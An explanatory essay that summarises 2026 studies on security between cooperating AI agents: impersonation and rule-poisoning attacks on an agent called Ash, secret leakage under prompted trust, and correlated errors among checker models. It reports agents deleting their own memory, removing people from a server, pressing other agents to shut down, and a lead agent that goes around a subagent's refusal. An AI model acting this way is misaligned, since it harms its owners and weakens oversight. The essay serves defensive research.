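*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six deployed agents for two weeks. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

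One researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash by switching to the owner's display name on Discord. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the name and deleted the files that held its memory and settings. The researcher was also able to reassign administrative access. Keeping the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions would have helped on Discord, but an agent that works across many services may not have one stable ID to check.

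Another researcher took control of Ash without pretending to be anyone else. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful ones. Ash followed them by trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Any agent that dealt with Ash at that point would have found the right account and a history of good behaviour.

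These cases show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often. The software was also at an early stage, and the attackers in both cases were people, not agents. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, and a persistent attacker needs only one success. The agents did resist many attacks; one refused to follow instructions hidden in an image and in encoded text, and wasn't fooled by more than a dozen variations of a fake administrator's command.

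### Does more trust bring more exposure?

Agents that trust one another seem likely to get more done and to be easier to exploit. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) treats this tension as established. The original evidence comes from *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents in 1,488 conversations across 19 fictional settings. One agent held confidential information, such as the password to a gold warehouse, and another asked for help. The researchers counted how often the first agent revealed more than the task required.

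| Model | Low trust | Middle | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Exposure clearly rose, but the researchers had set the level of trust with a sentence in the prompt, which told the holder that it trusted the other agent either very much or not at all. The result therefore shows that models reveal more to an agent they have been told to trust, which is close to following instructions. The experiment didn't test what happens when an agent earns trust through its behaviour.

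The evidence that trust also raises success is much weaker. Xu and colleagues don't define a separate measure of success, and the "success rates" they report for Llama (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its exposure rates. In some settings, exposure and success may be the same act. For example, when the warehouse is on fire and an employee asks for the password to help save the gold, revealing it counts as exposure but may also be the only way to do the job.

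Trust and safety will probably still conflict somewhat. In Chen's password game, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 paid for far fewer checks after a teammate had proved reliable. This saves money while the teammate stays reliable, but lets more errors through if it doesn't. How much harm this does depends on the teammate and on who might take it over.

### Limiting what a hostile partner can do

The planning agent can treat a partner's messages as claims instead of commands. If A writes that the manager has approved the contract, the planning agent should record that A reported an approval and check with the manager. Ordinary code can enforce part of this. A model without tools could read A's summary and fill in a form with the renewal date, notice period and penalties, and only the form would reach the model that acts. Hidden text could still cause a wrong date, but it would be much less likely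 to make the acting model send a payment. However, the form leaves out anything its designer didn't anticipate, such as A's warning that page 61 refers to a missing annex.

Limiting an agent's authority works even if an attacker fools the model. A planning agent that has no power to sign contracts can't sign one for an attacker, and A can't leak the manufacturer's highest acceptable price if it never received it. But people must then approve more steps, and work stops when an agent lacks a permission it needs. A can also still write a false summary, since that requires no special authority.

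Nipu and colleagues propose giving agents authority for short periods. The system can revoke this authority, and an agent can't get it through good behaviour alone. It must also meet other conditions, which depend on the authority it requests. They prove that a hijacked agent can't gain more authority by behaving well if the takeover weakens one of those conditions. But hidden text in a single contract might not weaken anything the system measures.

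Xu and colleagues tested two ways to protect confidential information. The first splits a secret among several agents so that none can reveal all of it. At high trust, this cut Llama's exposure rate from 71% to 38%, but at low trust the rate rose from 5% to 15%, which the researchers attribute to the extra messages between agents. The second adds a guardian agent that reviews replies before they go out, which cut Llama's rate at high trust to 36%. DeepSeek's rate started at 50% and fell only to 39% with the first method and 40% with the second. Both methods take extra time.

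Checking consequential actions protects the manufacturer against all three kinds of hostile partner, provided that a good record doesn't switch the checks off. Under the beta estimate, 40 correct summaries raise the break-even loss for a perfect check that costs 1 to 42. Suppose the planning agent adds a probability *h* that someone has taken the partner over, which no record can reduce. After *n* successes, the probability of failure is

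*q* = *h* + (1 − *h*)/(*n* + 2).

With *h* = 0.02 and *n* = 40, *q* is about 0.043, and the check is worth making once the loss from an error would exceed 23. Even a perfect record of unlimited length couldn't raise this threshold above 1/*h* = 50. *h* is a guess, and it should be higher for valuable contracts because attackers have more to gain from them.

### Confirmation from copies of one model

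The planning agent could also ask a second agent to check A's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this fails. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ].

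Suppose an agent falsely claims that a contract ends after one year, and each of two checkers has a 10% chance of accepting the claim. If their errors are independent, both accept it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept it 3.7% of the time. If they always make the same errors, both accept it 10% of the time, so adding the second checker doesn't reduce the risk.

Two copies of one model that read the same file with the same prompt differ only a little, because of random sampling, so text that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. *AgentCity* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that if an attacker compromised the one model behind several checkers, their errors would become almost perfectly correlated.

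Different models help less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation *φ*, they carry as much information as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

independent judges. With *φ* = 0.391, nine judges are worth about 2.2, and no number of further judges could raise this above 2.6. Perfect copies have *φ* = 1, so they are worth one judge however many there are. The nine models' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Some of the "errors" are debatable, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose.

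*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result for legal questions. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Related models can share wrong answers even more often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% by chance.

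Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps, using probes that read each model's verdict from its hidden state. The correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An accurate second checker may therefore be more useful than one that is merely different. But none of these experiments involved an attacker. Hidden text that hijacks one model may fail on another, so a different model could help more against a takeover than against ordinary mistakes.

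The planning agent can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. It asks both checkers, separately, whether the contract renews automatically and whether it doesn't. If both say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. But if the contract does renew and both consistently say it doesn't, their answers look like correct ones. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two checkers both accept 10 false claims out of 100, and the contradictions reveal 6 of them.

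A better safeguard is a source of evidence that the attacker doesn't control, such as a clean copy of the contract or a call to the manager on a number already on file. Doug and Mira, two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, did not use one when they checked an email claiming that an impostor had stolen their owner's Discord account. They correctly dismissed the email as a trick, but they confirmed this by asking that same account, and each treated the other's agreement as support. They would have reached the same conclusion if an impostor really had stolen the account.

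The planning agent also has to decide what to do when its advisers disagree. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a lead agent set out to change a computer's network settings. One of the agents under it refused because of the security risk. The lead agent then asked another, which called the change safe and made it. The lead agent never consulted two others that were available. Pausing work after any objection would have prevented this. But if three honest checkers each independently raised a false objection 5% of the time, this rule would pause about 14% of harmless work, and a hostile checker could pause all of it.
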